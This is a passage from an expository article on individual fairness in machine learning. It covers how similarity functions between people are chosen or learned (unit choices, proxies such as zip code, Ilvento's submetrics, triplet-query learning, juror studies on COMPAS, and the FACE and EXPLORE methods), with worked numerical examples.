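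The unit matters because it determines how much income one late payment counts for, which is $1,000 in the first column and $10,000 in the second. A's nearest neighbour switches from B to C when that amount reaches about $5,000. The lender can't use a convention about units to decide whether a late payment should count for more or less than that, because the answer depends on what the loan is for and which differences ought to matter.

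A common remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies among the applicants. This removes the units, but the exchange rate between features then depends on who applies. At a bank where the standard deviations are $20,000 for income and 1 for late payments, one late payment counts as much as a $20,000 difference in income, and C is nearest to A. At a bank where they are $10,000 and 4, one late payment counts as much as $2,500, and B is nearest to A.

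Features that aren't numerical, such as occupation, cause a related problem. Software often gives each occupation its own column, with a 1 for the person's occupation and a 0 for every other. Any two different occupations are then 1.4 apart, so a nurse is as far from a midwife as from a pilot. If the other features are standardised, a difference in occupation counts as much as a difference of 1.4 standard deviations in income.

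Smaller disturbances can also change who counts as a neighbour. Maity worked out how much error an audit can tolerate when the model's decisions stay fixed. If errors move each person's record by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between two people changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. A person's farthest neighbour can move $2\varepsilon$ away while the closest non-neighbour moves $2\varepsilon$ nearer, so the set of neighbours is certain to stay the same only if the gap between those two distances was originally more than $4\varepsilon$.

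Maity then added small random errors to three standard datasets, using ten neighbours per person. The neighbours changed much more easily in COMPAS (criminal defendants) than in Adult (census records) or Bank (records of a marketing campaign). Audit scores hardly changed for people whose neighbours were well separated from everyone else. These errors were much milder than a change of units, so the results show how close together people are in each dataset more than how badly a careless designer could distort an audit.

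The choice of distance matters more in some tasks than in others. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), swapping one distance for another made little difference to measured fairness in a hiring task, but in a fraud detection task one of the distances gave a clearly different result. A designer can't know how much the choice matters for a given task without trying several distances.

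### Too many features

Recording more about each person does not solve the problem of bad weights. Each added feature contributes a squared difference, so it can only increase a Euclidean distance or leave it the same. With more features, the distances between people also become more alike.

Suppose every feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With two features, the average distance between two people is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so some pairs are many times closer than others. With 100 features, the average distance is about 4.1 but the standard deviation is still about 0.24, so roughly 95% of pairs are between 3.6 and 4.6 apart. Almost everyone is about equally far from everyone else, and a small error in one record can change who counts as nearest.

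In *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, Peng, Gui and Wu (2024) find that searching for nearest neighbours becomes meaningless as the number of features grows. They tested three classical types of distance, including the Minkowski family, to which Euclidean distance belongs.

This conclusion is a bit too strong for most records about people. Their features overlap. For example, people with high incomes tend to have large savings, so 100 columns may behave more like ten. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) also shows that a noisy record's true neighbour can still be very likely to be the nearest one, even when all the distances are nearly equal. This depends on how quickly the real differences build up compared with the noise as features are added. A designer may therefore be safe adding informative features, but probably not every available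 column.

Under the Lipschitz condition, distances of around 4 are too large to limit how differently the bank treats any two people. If the designer divides all the distances by five, nearly every pair is allowed a difference of about 0.8, and the condition barely distinguishes close pairs from distant ones.

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* gives an extreme example of this. Suppose the records include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a complete DNA sequence, and the similarity function gives a distance of 0 to identical records and 1 to all others. Any two people are then at distance 1, so every possible decision rule satisfies the condition. A lender could defend any unequal treatment by pointing to some difference between the two applicants.

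Decisions about people often involve many features. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, gives the example of college applications, which include years of grades, test scores, essays and recommendations. She suspects that an experienced reader forms a view of a few underlying qualities, such as talent and work ethic, rather than comparing applications line by line. If so, a good similarity function could be fairly simple, but the person who has it in mind may be unable to write it down. This is one reason to try learning the function from people's comparisons instead.

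### What the records leave out

Ilvento also imagines a college applicant whose record shows a year away from school. The student may have been ill, dealt with a family problem, or been suspended. Suppose two applicants have the same grades, test scores and gap, but one was in hospital and the other was suspended. If the form records only the length of the gap, the distance between them is zero, and the college must give them the same chance of admission.

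Changing the weights can't fix this, because any function that uses only the recorded features has to treat two people with identical records as identical. The college needs another question on the form, or someone who can ask the applicant what happened. Ilvento recommends letting the people who judge similarity request more information and record what they find, though she expects this to be expensive. Collecting more information also makes the previous problem harder to solve, because a form that asks about everything relevant to anyone will have very many columns.

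Designers sometimes leave out protected attributes on purpose, hoping that two people who differ only in race or sex will count as the same. *iFair* finds each person's neighbours without using these attributes, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes similarity in terms of non-sensitive features.

If a similarity function ignores sensitive attributes, people from different groups count as similar when their other features match, but often those features don't match. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this approach too permissive because an apparently neutral feature like a zip code can closely track ethnicity.

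Suppose one ethnic group lives in one zip code and another group lives in the next, and a bank accepts everyone from the first and rejects everyone from the second. The auditor deletes ethnicity from the data but keeps zip code, giving each code its own column, which puts people from different zip codes at least 1.4 apart. If every applicant has five others from her own zip code who are closer than that, her five nearest neighbours in the data all come from there and got the same answer as she did. The consistency score is then a perfect 1, even though the bank rejected everyone in one ethnic group.

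Deleting the zip code as well might expose this bank, but other features can carry the same information, as Dwork and colleagues warned about browsing histories. Restoring ethnicity as an ordinary feature would make things worse, because the two groups would then count as even less similar. A designer who wants to correct for group differences has to use the attribute deliberately, as the university did when it added 150 points to Bea's and Bob's scores.

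### A new function for every decision

A similarity function that works for one decision may be useless for another. Late payments, for example, matter a great deal for a loan but very little for a nursing job. According to Ilvento, the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice is the need to construct a similarity function for each setting. A company that makes fifty kinds of decision would need about fifty functions and would have to defend the weights in each.

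The lender would also have to maintain them. Suppose it decides to measure income in tens of thousands, which makes C the nearest neighbour of A. If inflation then slightly more than doubles everyone's income while late payments stay the same, B becomes the nearest again, even though the formula hasn't changed and the three applicants are no better or worse off relative to one another.

Scores based on neighbours can change even faster. Zhao and Ng point out that their measure depends on the reference population, so an applicant's result can change when different people apply, even if her record and the decision about her stay the same. They suggest fixing a reference population when a system has to handle one person at a time. That makes the results stable, but someone still has to decide who belongs in that population and when to replace it.

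### One set of answers, two verdicts

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a fairness verdict can depend on the similarity measure. It introduces CAFFE, a testing tool that writes pairs of prompts differing only in the social group they mention. For example, one prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the other asks the same about straight men. The model fails the test if its two answers aren't similar enough.

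The researchers drew the topics from a set of 1,508 stereotypes and ran 10,858 pairs of prompts on each of three models. A pair failed if the similarity between its two answers was below 0.9, where 1 means the same. They calculated this similarity in several ways, including latent semantic analysis (LSA), based on which words tend to occur together, and a comparison of embeddings from BERT, an earlier language model.

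| Model | Failed tests, LSA | Failed tests, BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | at most 6.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | under 10% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 92% | under 10% |

An auditor using the first measure would call LLaMA-2 unfair in more than 90% of tests, compared with fewer than 10% using the second. A third measure, based on the topics of the answers, gave an average failure rate below 25%.

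Parziale and colleagues chose LSA for the rest of their study because it found the most failures. That would be a good reason if every failure were actually unfair. But they acknowledge that models can give varied yet appropriate answers, and that their measures can miss subtle bias. An answer about the lives of gay men might reasonably mention things that an answer about straight men would not. Language models also tend to vary their wording from one run to the next, so some pairs would probably fail even if the two prompts were identical.

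Part of the disagreement may again arise because the measures use different scales. A similarity of 0.9 on one needn't mean the same as 0.9 on another, so a separate threshold for each measure might bring the failure rates closer together. The researchers leave the choice of those thresholds to the person running the test.

The study is only indirect evidence about similarity between people. CAFFE assumes that the two prompts in each pair deserve equivalent answers and measures how different the answers are, so it concerns $D$, the distance between outputs in the Lipschitz condition, rather than $d$, the distance between people. The three models are also old, and newer ones might fail more or less often. Neither point explains the gap between the columns, since both measures were applied to answers from the same models.

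### The advantages of a written rule

A hand-made rule has one great advantage, which is that people can read it and find its mistakes. An earlier version of the AIF360 documentation gave a different formula for the consistency score:

$$1 - \frac{1}{n k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\hat y_i - \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat y_j\,\right|.$$

The formula subtracts the sum of the neighbours' outcomes where it should subtract their average. With five neighbours, a bank that accepts everyone has a difference of $|1 - 5| = 4$ for each person and scores 0.2, while a bank that rejects everyone scores a perfect 1. Both banks treat all their applicants alike, so both should score 1. The current documentation has the corrected version, and *iFair* also reports fixing a small bug in the formula from the 2013 paper that introduced the score.

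People can contest the weights in a written rule in the same way. An applicant who learns that one late payment counts for as much as $10,000 of income can argue that this is too harsh, and the lender has to defend a specific number. They may not need to agree on the exact figure. If one thinks it should be $8,000 and the other $15,000, they still agree that C is A's nearest neighbour, because both figures are above $5,000. An auditor can look for such agreement by running the test with several plausible sets of weights and reporting which results change.

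A similarity function set by hand can also be easy to correct. A college that learns about the suspended student can add a question to its form, and a bank that discovers a problem with its use of zip codes can remove them from the distance. This works only if outsiders can see the rule, which is why Dwork and colleagues wanted similarity functions to be public. It also works best when the rule is short. An algorithm that learns from people's comparisons or past data may find better weights than a committee would, but it may set thousands of them, too many for an applicant to challenge one by one.

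## How can similarity be learned from people's comparisons?

An admissions reader may be able to say whether Ann is more like Ben or Cal even if they can't write a formula for how alike two applicants are. This kind of question is called a triplet query. With enough answers, a computer can work out distances between applicants that fit them, without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

Ilvento's method learns similarity from a human arbiter using many triplet queries and only a few numerical ones, on the idea that triplet queries are much easier to answer. In a triplet query, the arbiter only compares two people's distances from a third, while a numerical query requires an actual distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people have no practice in giving such numbers, and each answer has to be consistent with the earlier ones. For example, an arbiter who has put Ann 0.2 from Ben, and Ben 0.3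 from Cal, can't then put Ann 0.7 from Cal, because that would break the triangle inequality.

Its arbiter is an idealised person who knows the field, has no explicit biases, never changes her mind, and gives numerical answers that always agree with her triplet answers. If there are several arbiters, they agree about everything. The mathematics does not cover how to find such people or handle their disagreements.

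### Only overestimates break the condition

Nobody could judge every pair among 1,000 applicants one at a time. But a learned similarity function doesn't have to get every distance right. Overestimating a distance is much worse than underestimating it, because an underestimate only makes the Lipschitz condition stricter, while an overestimate can allow two similar people to be treated too differently.

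A learned distance can allow treatment the arbiter considers unfair only if it overestimates the arbiter's own distance. Suppose the arbiter thinks two loan applicants are 0.3 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by up to 30 percentage points. If the learned distance is 0.2, the bank must keep their chances within 20 points, which also satisfies the arbiter. If the learned distance is 0.5, the bank may give one applicant a 90% chance and the other 40%, which the arbiter would call unfair.

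Ilvento calls a function that never overestimates by more than a small amount $\alpha$ an $\alpha$-submetric. If $d$ is the arbiter's distance and $d'$ the learned one, this means

$$d'(x, y) \le d(x, y) + \alpha \quad \text{for every pair of people } x \text{ and } y.$$

Underestimates can restrict the bank too much, though. A function that puts everyone at distance zero is a perfect submetric, but it forces the bank to treat all its applicants alike. So a submetric also needs to preserve a reasonable amount of the true distances. Ilvento's test uses two numbers, the share of pairs that are well preserved and the fraction of its true distance that a pair must keep to count as well preserved. For example, a submetric might keep at least half of the true distance for 88% of pairs.

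### Measuring everyone from one person

The simplest way to get a safe underestimate is to pick one reference person, $r$, and compare how far other people are from her:

$$d_r(x, y) = |\,d(r, x) - d(r, y)\,|.$$

If one applicant is 0.2 from the reference person and another is 0.6 from her, the triangle inequality implies that the two applicants are at least 0.4 apart. For the same reason, $d_r$ never exceeds the true distance.

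For 1,000 applicants, this reduces the work from 499,500 numerical queries to 999. Triplet queries then replace nearly all of those:

1. The arbiter sorts the applicants by their distance from the reference person. To place a new applicant, she says whether the reference person is more like the new applicant or more like the one in the middle of the list. Her answer rules out half of the list, and she repeats the comparison in the other half. In a list of 500 people, this takes about nine answers.
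2. She gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the sorted list.
3. If those two numbers differ by more than $\alpha$, the algorithm cuts the list in half and asks her for the distances at the ends of each half. It keeps cutting until the two ends of every range are within $\alpha$ of each other.
4. The algorithm gives everyone in a range the distance of the nearest person in it.

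The number of triplet queries grows in proportion to $N \log N$ for $N$ people, or about 9,000 for 1,000 applicants. The number of numerical queries grows only with $1/\alpha$ or $\log N$, whichever is larger. If the applicants' distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, four rounds of cutting produce 16 ranges, each about 0.06 wide. Seventeen numerical answers are enough to label the ends of these ranges.

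The rounding in the last step can create small overestimates. For example, two applicants at distances 0.29 and 0.30 from the reference person fall in neighbouring ranges that start at 0.2 and 0.3. The algorithm records their distances as 0.2 and 0.3, so they appear to be 0.1 apart, although their true distances from her differ by only 0.01. Rounding lowers each distance by at most $\alpha$, so the overestimate can't exceed $\alpha$. Subtracting $\alpha$ from every learned distance, and setting any negative result to zero, removes the overestimate.

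### Why one reference person isn't enough

Suppose Fay and Gus are both 0.5 from Rosa, the reference person. The learned distance between them is then $|0.5 - 0.5| = 0$, so a college has to give them the same chance of admission. But their true distance could be anything from 0 to 1. They might be nearly identical, or they might differ from Rosa in opposite ways, with one brilliant and lazy and the other slow and hard-working.

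If the true distance between Fay and Gus is 1, the submetric also contradicts the arbiter's own comparisons. She would say that Fay is more like Rosa than like Gus, but the learned distances are 0.5 from Fay to Rosa and 0 from Fay to Gus. Ilvento accepts that this can happen and that it matters in some settings. For example, most people would object to a tax system that treated the richest and the poorest alike but the middle class differently. If a middle earner were the only reference person, the learned distance between the richest and the poorest could easily be zero. The Lipschitz condition would not rule out such a system, because it never requires people to be treated differently.

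More reference people help. The arbiter might place applicants on a flat map, with Fay and Gus 1 unit apart and Rosa halfway between them. Sam is on the line between Fay and Rosa, and Tess is off to one side.

| Reference person | Distance to Fay | Distance to Gus | Learned distance between Fay and Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tess | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Sam | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

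None of these learned distances exceeds the true distance, so the algorithm can safely keep the largest, 0.6. Sam is useful because he is close to Fay. In general, if a reference person is at distance $g$ from one member of a pair, the learned distance falls short of the true one by at most $2g$. Here the shortfall is 0.4, twice the distance from Sam to Fay.

A good set of reference people therefore has someone near almost everybody. Ilvento calculates how many the algorithm would need if it chose them at random. Let $b$ be the share of the population that a person in a crowded region has close by, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of failure. Then

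$$\frac{1}{b} \ln \frac{1}{b\,\delta}$$

reference people are enough. In one of her illustrations, an invented population on a square, 31% of people have at least 4% of the population within 0.1 of them. With $b = 0.04$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 156 reference people. Sorting 1,000 applicants once for each of them would take about 1.4 million triplet queries, which is more than the number of pairs the method was supposed to avoid judging. Even then the guarantee would cover only the people in crowded regions, and it would allow their distances to shrink by as much as 0.6.

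Ilvento describes these bounds as conservative, and a sensible designer would skip any candidate who is close to an existing reference person. The guarantee is weak largely because it has to hold for any similarity function. A designer who knows the form of the function can do much better. If the arbiter compares applicants on two underlying qualities, using straight-line distance, then everyone's position can be determined from their distances to three reference people who aren't in a line. Rosa, Sam and Tess would be enough to place Fay and Gus on the map, and the learned distance between Fay and Gus would be exactly 1.

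Calling the arbiter back for every new applicant would defeat the purpose, so Ilvento proposes training a set of classifiers on the arbiter's earlier answers. Each classifier predicts the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant is within 0.25 of Rosa, and the algorithm combines these predictions into an estimated distance. This works only if the recorded features contain what the arbiter was looking at. If arbiters agree with each other but no classifier can reproduce their judgments, Ilvento doubts that an institution should automate the decision.

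The paper is entirely theoretical. One variant lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and allows limited errors in her numerical answers. But even then, she never answers a triplet query incorrectly when the difference is clear.

### Answers with mistakes in them

Real people do sometimes give wrong answers, and Olson and colleagues designed their method for that case. It needs no numerical queries. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for data in which judges compare things two at a time. In the version for triplets, the probability that someone calls person $i$ more like $j$ than like $k$ is

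$$\frac{e^{d^2(i,k)}}{e^{d^2(i,j)} + e^{d^2(i,k)}}.$$

Suppose the squared distance from Ann to Ben is 1 and from Ann to Cal is 3. The probability of the answer "Ben" is $e^3/(e^1 + e^3)$, or $20.1/22.8$, which is 0.88. About 12% of answers will wrongly pick Cal. Only the gap between the two squared distances matters, so squared distances of 11 and 13 would give the same result. With no gap, the two answers are equally likely, and with a gap of 4, people pick the nearer person 98% of the time.

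Triplet answers without mistakes reveal only the order of the distances. Doubling every distance would leave all the answers unchanged, so Ilvento has to add some numerical queries. Mistakes are useful because, if people make them in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, their frequency reveals the sizes of the gaps between distances. For example, a group that picks Ben 88% of the time implies a gap of 2.

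But the distances learned this way also depend on how consistently the respondents answer. Suppose a second group agrees with the first about who is more like whom but answers more carefully, picking Ben 98% of the time. The implied gap is now 4. If the gap doubles for every triplet, all the squared distances double and every distance grows by about 40%. Using more careful judges would then weaken the applicants' protection, because larger distances permit larger differences in treatment. Triplet answers can't determine how much difference in treatment a unit of distance should permit, so someone still has to decide that.

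The model also treats each mistake as an independent accident, so it does nothing about the shared biases that Fleisher warned of.

### From answers to a matrix

Olson and colleagues assume that the true similarity function is a Mahalanobis distance with matrix $K$. With 20 features, $K$ has 210 separate entries, but they also assume it has low rank, meaning that only a few combinations of features matter. If three combinations matter, then $K = AA^\top$, where $A$ is a table with 20 rows and three columns, so the algorithm has to find 60 numbers instead of 210. The table is an embedding that turns each person's 20 features into three. The low-rank assumption fits Ilvento's suspicion that experienced readers compare applicants on a few underlying qualities.

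To judge a candidate table, the algorithm checks how well it predicts the answers. For each answer, let $g$ be the squared distance to the person the judge rejected minus the squared distance to the person the judge chose. The algorithm looks for the table with the lowest average cost, where the cost of one answer is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-g}\right).$$

If Ann's squared distances to Ben and Cal are 1 and 3, the loss is 0.13 for the answer "Ben" and 2.13 for the answer "Cal". The algorithm uses gradient descent. It calculates how the average loss would change if each entry of $A$ rose slightly, moves all the entries a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

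From a bad starting point, this procedure has no guarantee of converging quickly to the right answer. Close to the true table, the cost behaves well and each step brings the algorithm nearer. So Olson and colleagues first calculate a good place to start, in three stages:

1. For each person $i$, the algorithm uses the answers about $i$ to set up a random walk among everyone else. The walk tends to move towards people whom the judges consider unlike $i$. In the long run, the share of time it spends at person $j$ is proportional to $e^{d^2(i,j)}$. If the walk for Ann spends 7.4 times as long at Cal as at Ben, then Cal's squared distance from Ann is greater than Ben's by 2.
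2. Taking logarithms gives everyone's squared distance from $i$, except for an unknown constant that is the same for all of them. The algorithm collects these figures for every $i$ in one large table and removes the constants by subtracting averages.
3. It then finds the combinations of features that best account for the table. This is an eigenvector problem, and mathematicians call such methods spectral.

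Theorem 1 of the paper says how close the learned matrix $\hat K$ gets to the true matrix $K_\star$ after $T$ steps of gradient descent with $n$ people:

$$\|\hat K - K_\star\| \lesssim e^{-T} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term is the error from stopping the computation early, and it is close to zero within a dozen steps. The second is the error from limited data, and it halves when the number of people doubles.

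That rate is fast, but the theorem applies only when judges answer a fixed share of all possible triplets. The number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of people, so doubling the number of people takes about eight times as many answers. Sixty numbers could probably be estimated from far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also requires that the people come from a population without too many extreme outliers, and that the distances between them aren't all nearly equal.

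Unlike a submetric, $\hat K$ can be wrong in either direction, so some learned distances will be overestimates. A cautious designer could subtract a margin from all of them, as in Ilvento's method. The theorem doesn't determine how large the margin should be, because the constant factor is unknown.

### Tests on simulated judges

Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on several sets of 120 invented people with 20 features each, and on real records about employment, credit card default, diabetes and other subjects. All the answers were simulated, even for the real records. For each dataset, they drew a random matrix of rank three as the true similarity function, and a computer answered about half of all possible triplet queries according to the Bradley-Terry model. For 120 people that makes roughly 840,000 answers, which would take one person more than 2,300 hours at ten seconds each.

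The algorithm converged quickly to the random matrix in every setting. The researchers then trained a neural network to be accurate and to be fair according to the learned function, and checked whether it was also fair according to the true one. For their preferred measure, they took each person in the data, found a similar record on which the network did worse, and divided the network's error on that record by its error on the original. An average ratio close to 1 means that these small changes to a person's record barely increase the error. On the five datasets in the main part of the paper, the averages under the learned and true functions differ by at most 0.6%.

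The appendix covers more datasets and reports a stricter measure, which divides the difference in treatment between each pair of people by the distance between them and takes the largest result. This measure is much closer to the original Lipschitz condition.

| Dataset | Average measure, learned function | Average measure, true function | Worst pair, learned function | Worst pair, true function |
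|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Credit card default | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Crime in US communities | 1.11 | 1.18 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Invented people, moderately correlated features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

On the crime data, even the average measure differs by 6%, and the gaps for the worst pair can be very large. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the measure, since dividing by a tiny distance magnifies tiny errors. That is reasonable, but the last row is still a concern. Some pair there has a treatment gap 26.1 times its true distance, while no pair has a gap of more than 13.6 times its learned distance. The algorithm must therefore have overestimated that pair's distance by a factor of at least 1.9, and this kind of error breaks fairness. An auditor with access only to the learned function would have thought the worst violation was about half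 as bad as it was.

The tables also don't include a network trained with a wrong similarity function, such as plain Euclidean distance. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the good average result comes from learning the similarity function.

In simulations, the algorithm can usually recover a similarity function that has the assumed form when mistakes in the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers built both assumptions into the data, so the simulations can't establish whether either holds for real people.

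### What real people have been asked

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, were among the first to use human judgments. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and didn't rush. Each participant read short profiles of the same 200 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail. The task took about 71 minutes, or 21 seconds per defendant.

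The researchers then tried three ways of learning a Mahalanobis distance from the risk ratings:

- Large Margin Nearest Neighbor pulls defendants with the same rating together and pushes those with other ratings out of the neighbourhood.
- Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering spreads out pairs with different ratings while keeping pairs with the same rating close.
- Least Squared-residual Metric Learning turns the ratings into triplets. For example, a defendant rated 2 should be closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5.

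The first two treat the ratings as mere labels, so that "extremely unlikely" is as different from "unlikely" as from "extremely likely".

Wang and colleagues trained each method on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, over ten random splits. The learned distances were only slightly better than Euclidean distance at predicting a defendant's rating from his five nearest neighbours, but clearly better at putting triplets in the right order. They also tried the triplet method on scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that had assessed the same defendants. Euclidean distance put 40% of those triplets in the wrong order, against 37% to 39% for the learned distances. For triplets with larger differences in score, the error was 35% with Euclidean distance and about 30% with the learned distances. They describe this as a large margin, which seems overstated, since random guessing would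 get 50% wrong.

A bigger problem is that nobody asked the jurors who was similar to whom. Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from the risk ratings, partly because ratings are easier to obtain than new comparisons. But a juror might rate both a teenager arrested for a second burglary and a 50-year-old with a long record of petty theft as "likely" to reoffend, and still think them very different cases. The payment scheme probably strengthened the focus on prediction, because jurors earned an extra ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do and lost ten cents for each that didn't. The learned functions therefore describe who seems equally likely to reoffend, which is at most part of what should make two people count as similar.

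On average, the jurors granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but the rate for individual jurors ranged from 0% to 76.5%. A similarity function learned from bail decisions could therefore look quite different from one learned from risk ratings, and could depend heavily on which juror made the decisions. The jurors may still have agreed about similarity, since a strict juror and a lenient one can agree on which defendants are alike but draw the line for bail in different places.

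Later studies have come closer to asking about similarity itself. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) studied which features a similarity function for defendants should include. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. In each pair, an algorithm had labelled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants said whether this was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group.

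Adding race, age or sex to the criminal history made no significant difference to the share of "fair" answers, which was 54% with criminal history alone, 56% with race, 58% with age and 54% with sex. Nguyen and colleagues conclude, partly from participants' written reasons and legal arguments, that a similarity function should use age and sex but ignore race. The votes alone are weak support for treating the three features differently. More than half of the answers accepted opposite labels for the two defendants, even though the researchers had selected them as nearly identical. In the paper's example, both defendants have 15 previous arrests, and one has one previous conviction while the other has two.

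The most direct evidence so far comes from Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*. Ten people looked at pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether a risk assessment system should treat the two similarly. They judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, from profiles that left out race. Agreement was moderate, with scores of 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah took the majority's answer for each pair and fitted one Mahalanobis matrix to each set. The model for the probability that a pair counts as similar is

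$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(1 - d)}},$$

which is 50% at a distance of 1 and 92% at a distance of 0.5. A distance of 1 therefore has a definite meaning, as the point where a pair is as likely to count as similar as not.

Shah also asked people how much the treatment of similar defendants may differ, which triplet answers don't determine. Sixty other participants, half of them Black and half white, saw pairs of defendants within a distance of 1 of each other, along with their risk scores, and said whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. The typical Black participant was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of about 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the typical white participant, that gap was about 0.06, though the data don't firmly establish a difference between the two groups. A designer could use such answers to set the fixed factor in the Lipschitz condition.

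Every pair in Shah's study came from a single racial group, so the learned matrices give no information about how similar a Black defendant is to a white one. Shah points out that a system could satisfy within-group constraints while giving everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. Dwork and colleagues thought human insight was most necessary for comparisons across groups.

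All of these studies used ratings or yes-or-no questions. No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have put triplet queries to real people about a fairness decision, even though both Ilvento and Olson and colleagues recommend such queries because people should find them easy. Researchers in other fields do use them. *AlignFace* (2026) asked 78 people which of two faces was more similar to a reference face, and discarded trials in which between 30% and 70% of participants chose the same face. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it discards information, because under the Bradley-Terry model close calls are evidence that two distances are nearly equal. It left 8,880 judgments, about 1% of the number that Olson and colleagues simulated for 120 people, even though comparing faces takes much less time than reading three criminal records.

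## How can similarity be learned from existing data?

Learning similarity by asking people requires many answers, and a designer may already have data that could replace some of them. For example, a list of baby names provides words that a résumé-screening program should treat alike. Several methods build a similarity function from such data without triplet queries or any other comparisons between individuals.

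In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree. They propose collecting the cases people agree on and fitting a distance to them. They call two people or texts comparable if they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, like two résumés identical except for the applicant's name.

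### Removing the directions that shouldn't matter

Their first method, FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings), needs a group of items that someone has declared comparable. If the members of the group should count as the same, the differences among them shouldn't matter, so FACE finds the directions in which the group varies most and removes them from the distance.

Suppose each person is a point on a plot, and the members of a comparable group are spread out horizontally but at about the same height. Two other people differ by 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, so their squared straight-line distance is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. After FACE removes the horizontal axis, only the vertical difference counts, so the squared distance is 1.

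An embedding may have hundreds of numbers, and the directions to remove rarely match a single one of them. FACE therefore works in three steps:

1. It subtracts the group's average from each member's embedding, which leaves only the differences within the group.
2. It finds the $k$ directions in which these differences are largest. The designer chooses $k$.
3. It uses the Mahalanobis distance with the matrix $\hat\Sigma = I - QQ^\top$, where $I$ is the matrix that gives ordinary straight-line distance and the columns of $Q$ are the $k$ directions.

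If the members of the group also differ in ways that do matter, FACE may remove part of a relevant trait. Mukherjee and colleagues put a limit on the resulting error, and part of that limit is a bias term:

$$b = \frac{1}{r - 1}.$$

Here $r$ is the variance within the group due to sensitive attributes, in the direction where that variance is smallest, divided by the largest variance due to anything else. As $r$ falls from 5 to 1.5, $b$ rises from 0.25 to 2. As the group grows, the rest of the limit shrinks but $b$ stays the same.

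The error is the gap between the learned matrix and the correct one. For two matrices of this kind that remove the same number of directions, the gap can't exceed 1, so a limit of 2 guarantees nothing. The guarantee is useful only when $r$ is above 2.

Even a bias of 0.25 allows large errors. On the two-dimensional plot, the removed direction could be tilted by about 14 degrees from the horizontal. The learned squared distance between the two people above could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 2.95, when it should be 1. At the upper end, the distance itself is about 1.7 times its correct value, and overestimates are the errors that allow unfair treatment.

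### Learning from labelled pairs

The second method, EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression), is for data in which pairs are labelled comparable or incomparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{d^2}},$$

where $d^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two members of the pair. The probability is 100% at a squared distance of 0, 54% at 1, and 9% at 3. The algorithm adjusts the matrix in small steps to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. After each step, it corrects any matrix that would produce negative squared distances.

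Suppose one pair differs by 3 horizontally and 1 vertically and is labeled "comparable", and another differs by 1 horizontally and 3 vertically and is labeled "incomparable".

| Matrix | Squared distance, comparable pair | Chance of the label "comparable" | Squared distance, incomparable pair | Chance of the label "comparable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 10 | under 0.01% | 10 | under 0.01% |
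| Horizontal axis removed | 1 | 54% | 9 | 0.02% |

The second matrix makes this combination of labels almost 6,000 times as probable as the first, so it fits the data much better.

The choice between the methods depends on how clean the data are. A group of 1,200 comparable names gives 719,400 comparable pairs, and FACE can use all of them. But if the group's members differ in relevant ways, FACE can easily learn the wrong similarity function. EXPLORE tolerates inconsistent labels better. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend FACE when people can supply a uniform group, and EXPLORE when there is less agreement about what is comparable.

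### What baby names can and can't correct

They tested both methods on word embeddings, which pick up associations from their training text. For example, European American names may lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do. They ran ten tests for such associations. Three were for harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and seven were for unwanted ones, such as male names with careers and female names with family.

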